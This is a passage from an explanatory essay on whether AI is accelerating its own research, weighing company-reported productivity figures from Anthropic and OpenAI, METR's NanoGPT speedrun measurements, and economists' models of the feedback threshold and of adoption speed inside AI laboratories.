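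Training also takes time, often several months for a leading system. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Companies will also keep buying chips, as far as the power supply allows, so they will be less constrained than the fixed-hardware case assumes.

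### What AI companies report about themselves

People who say that recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by it. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, sorts out the meanings. Some use the term for any case of AI helping to improve AI. That would include AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that in 2025 found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to accelerate progress, or for research that AI does entirely alone.

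AI has become a large part of research at the leading companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots and then, from 2025, let agents write and edit whole files. Claude wrote less than 5 percent of Anthropic's code before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Simon Willison (2026) described a chart in which OpenAI tracked its own spending. These and other figures from the two companies appear below.

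| Company | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code that Claude wrote | under 5%, early 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times that, spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made a better research decision than a person | 50%, models of 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by its own coding agents | early 2026 level | 100 times that, July 2026 |
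| OpenAI | Daily AI spending by the median researcher | near $0, February 2026 | about $600, late August 2026 |

Most of these measures record activity. Eight times as many lines of code could mean a much smaller gain in finished work, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang found for software releases. A hundredfold rise in OpenAI's spending on AI is easy to achieve from a tiny starting point. Willison guessed that the steep climb in late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

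The comparison of research decisions is more informative because it tests judgement. Claude at first matched people, and later beat them nearly two-thirds of the time. But a long project takes more than choosing well at a given moment, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

Anthropic's staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people still supervised the work. But the company has not found a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress.

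In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little change. If he is right, the company's researchers were using much more AI while the AI's ability to do their work alone hardly changed.

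METR has tried to measure, from outside the AI companies, how much AI agents contribute to AI research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people now need about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500, to speed up training by another 1 percent, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It then let six AI models work alone from the March 2026 record, with budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 percent. The models made only small contributions.

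*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches can fill many baskets on its first day and few on its second. A burst of improvements from a new agent is therefore weak evidence about its later pace, unless the next version can find improvements that this one can't.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

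Cunningham and eight other economists have tried to work out whether AI research already speeds itself up enough to keep accelerating. They use Epoch AI's capability index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double researchers' productivity. The economists put this threshold at about 15 percent more research productivity for each point on the index.

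They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become almost twelve times as productive. Cunningham and his co-authors think even fourfold is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

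The calculation depends heavily on *r* being 1. The economists got that value by dividing a threefold yearly rise in software efficiency by a threefold yearly rise in research effort. The same quick method tripled the estimate for Stockfish. If *r* were a third, the threshold would be three times as high, and AI research would be far below it. If *r* were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips, the threshold would be under 8 percent, and Anthropic's fourfold gain would already exceed it.

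An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If staff productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four would have added about 19 percent. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect has been growing, though METR calls the calibration "very loose". Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

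Measured capabilities are better evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research than any company's account of its work. Epoch AI's capabilities index has stayed close to its trend since 2024, and GPT-6 Astra is also close to that trend. The companies were adding chips and staff throughout, so if AI had also made their research several times as productive, the index should probably have risen faster. The extra research may only have compensated for ideas getting harder to find, or work from the summer of 2026 may not yet have reached a released model.

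An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient, and progress would then depend on people improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

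Before most of this evidence appeared, forecasters judged a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave an 8 percent chance.

### Fast adoption in the laboratory

Historians who argue that technologies spread slowly have mostly studied buyers, who had to rebuild around machines designed by others. But an AI company uses systems it designed itself. Its staff know how those systems work and can fix their faults, and much of their work is code that a computer can test within minutes.

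If the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude followed a logistic curve from 5 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent in May 2026, it took about 15 months to go from 10 to 90 percent. Even hybrid corn in Iowa took more than three times as long. Writing code is only one part of AI research, and the easiest to automate, so automating the whole of that research will take longer. But the usual reasons for slow adoption hardly apply inside AI laboratories, so the slow spread of past technologies is a poor reason to expect AI capabilities to improve slowly. The obstacles that matter there are scarce chips, ideas that are getting harder to find, and research tasks that AI still can't do.

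The old delays remain outside the laboratory. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A system could become very good at making software run faster without getting much better at managing a building site or negotiating with a supplier, partly because good data on such work are scarce. AI research could then accelerate while economic growth hardly changed. Mathematics and programming would probably advance first. Narrow capabilities might still lead to broad ones, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn new jobs from a few examples.

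Customers that adopt AI slowly could still hold back AI companies by limiting the money available for chips. The companies pay for chips partly from sales and partly with funds from investors who expect those sales to grow. If *r* is below 1 on a fixed set of chips, fast progress depends on buying more of them, so the speed at which banks, hospitals and factories adopt AI will affect how quickly the systems improve. If *r* is well above 1, a company could make its systems far more capable with the chips it already owns, before most of its customers had finished installing the previous version.
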